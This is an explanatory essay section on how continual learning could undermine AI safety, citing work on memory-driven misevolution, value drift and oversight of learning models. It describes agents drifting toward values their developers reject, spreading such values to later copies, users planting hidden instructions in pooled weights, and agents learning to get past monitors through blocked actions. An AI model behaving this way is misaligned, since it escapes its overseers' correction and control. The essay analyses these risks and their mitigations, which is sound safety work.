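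An agent can still become unsafe when its weights are fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) followed an agent that accumulated memories in a service role. It behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then deteriorated suddenly at round 60. But people can read and delete a harmful memory, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful lesson from the weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, adds that a fixed system can also become unsafe because the world changes around it. For example, an agent that can't learn about a new kind of invoice fraud will keep falling for it.

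### When the words in a rule change meaning

An agent could also keep its rules but change what they apply to. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025) compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals, which the child may have cared about all along. In Herd's main example, an AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that some animals or AI systems are people, and saves that conclusion to memory. It then acts very differently on the same values. Developers would find this hard to prevent, because learning new facts and categories is also what makes the agent useful.

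*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post from June 2026, describes how such conclusions could build up. An agent whose aims conflict, such as helping its employer and being honest with suppliers, may decide which matters more. An agent without lasting memory loses that decision when the session ends, but one that keeps it can build on it, and might eventually replace many ordinary values with one simple principle that its developers would reject. If copies share memories or weight updates, the change can spread, and values that favour influencing later copies would be especially likely to spread. Patel raises the related danger that a malicious user could plant a hidden instruction in the pooled model.

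More generally, according to the post, safety training would lose its "last-mover advantage". Developers now make the final changes to a model, but a model that learns from its work would keep changing after safety training ends. Dangerous information that developers left out of the training data could reach the model later, one harmless-looking piece at a time. An agent that learns from every action a monitoring system blocks would also, in effect, be practising how to get past the monitor.

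### Supervising a model that learns

Both posts give reasons for hope. Herd pointed out that researchers can already study changing beliefs with simple memory systems, and later wrote that he had become somewhat more optimistic, though still not very. The June post argues that the risks are much smaller when updates are limited and readable. If memories were in plain language, a monitor could check what an agent has come to believe as well as what it is doing. Developers could skip the weight update whenever a monitor rejects an action, so the agent never learns from it. They could also correct a newly discovered fault quickly and repeat some character training every day. An honest agent that remembers what it did might explain its reasons better.

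Choosing which examples to train on may help too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage to safety training, and that leaving them out preserved much more of it while the models still learned their tasks well. This could be harder in a system like Titans, which uses large gradients to decide what to remember, because the same filter might remove the most useful examples.

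The Oxford initiative proposes a limit on how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, with a new test whenever it crosses the limit. Measuring from the tested version matters because small daily changes can add up. After 250 daily updates of one unit each, the weights would be 250 units away if every update moved them in the same direction, but only about 16 units away (the square root of 250) if the directions were random. Distance is still a crude guide, since a small change in the wrong place could remove a refusal. The initiative therefore also wants tools that check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but no mature version exists. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single test before release, and thinks governments would be unwise to fix detailed rules before they know what they are regulating.

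### Whether slow progress is welcome

In January 2026 the Oxford initiative was somewhat reassured that continual learning had not yet reached leading models at scale. If a model's weights stay fixed, a safety test remains informative for as long as the model is in use. A longer wait also gives researchers time to build better monitoring and regulators time to replace one-off approval. The extra time helps only if they use it and can prepare before they have a capable learner to study. The experiments on small models suggest that they can do at least some of this preparation.

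The case against delay starts from the toy calculation, in which continual learning adds more ability at once the later it arrives. If the first agents to learn on the job are fairly weak, their mistakes do little damage and people can learn from them. An invoice agent that drifts, for example, costs a wholesaler some money. If learning arrives only after AI has taken over AI research, the first system to drift could be the one designing its successors. This view assumes that other abilities keep growing in the meantime and that learning arrives too quickly for people to practise on weaker versions.

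Patel's partial steps would reduce the conflict only if they were spread over years. If AI is doing the research, as in *AI 2027*, the steps could come only months apart, leaving regulators little time to learn from one before the next, however long the first step took to arrive. To provide time without enlarging the jump, a deliberate slowdown would also have to hold back AI's other abilities.
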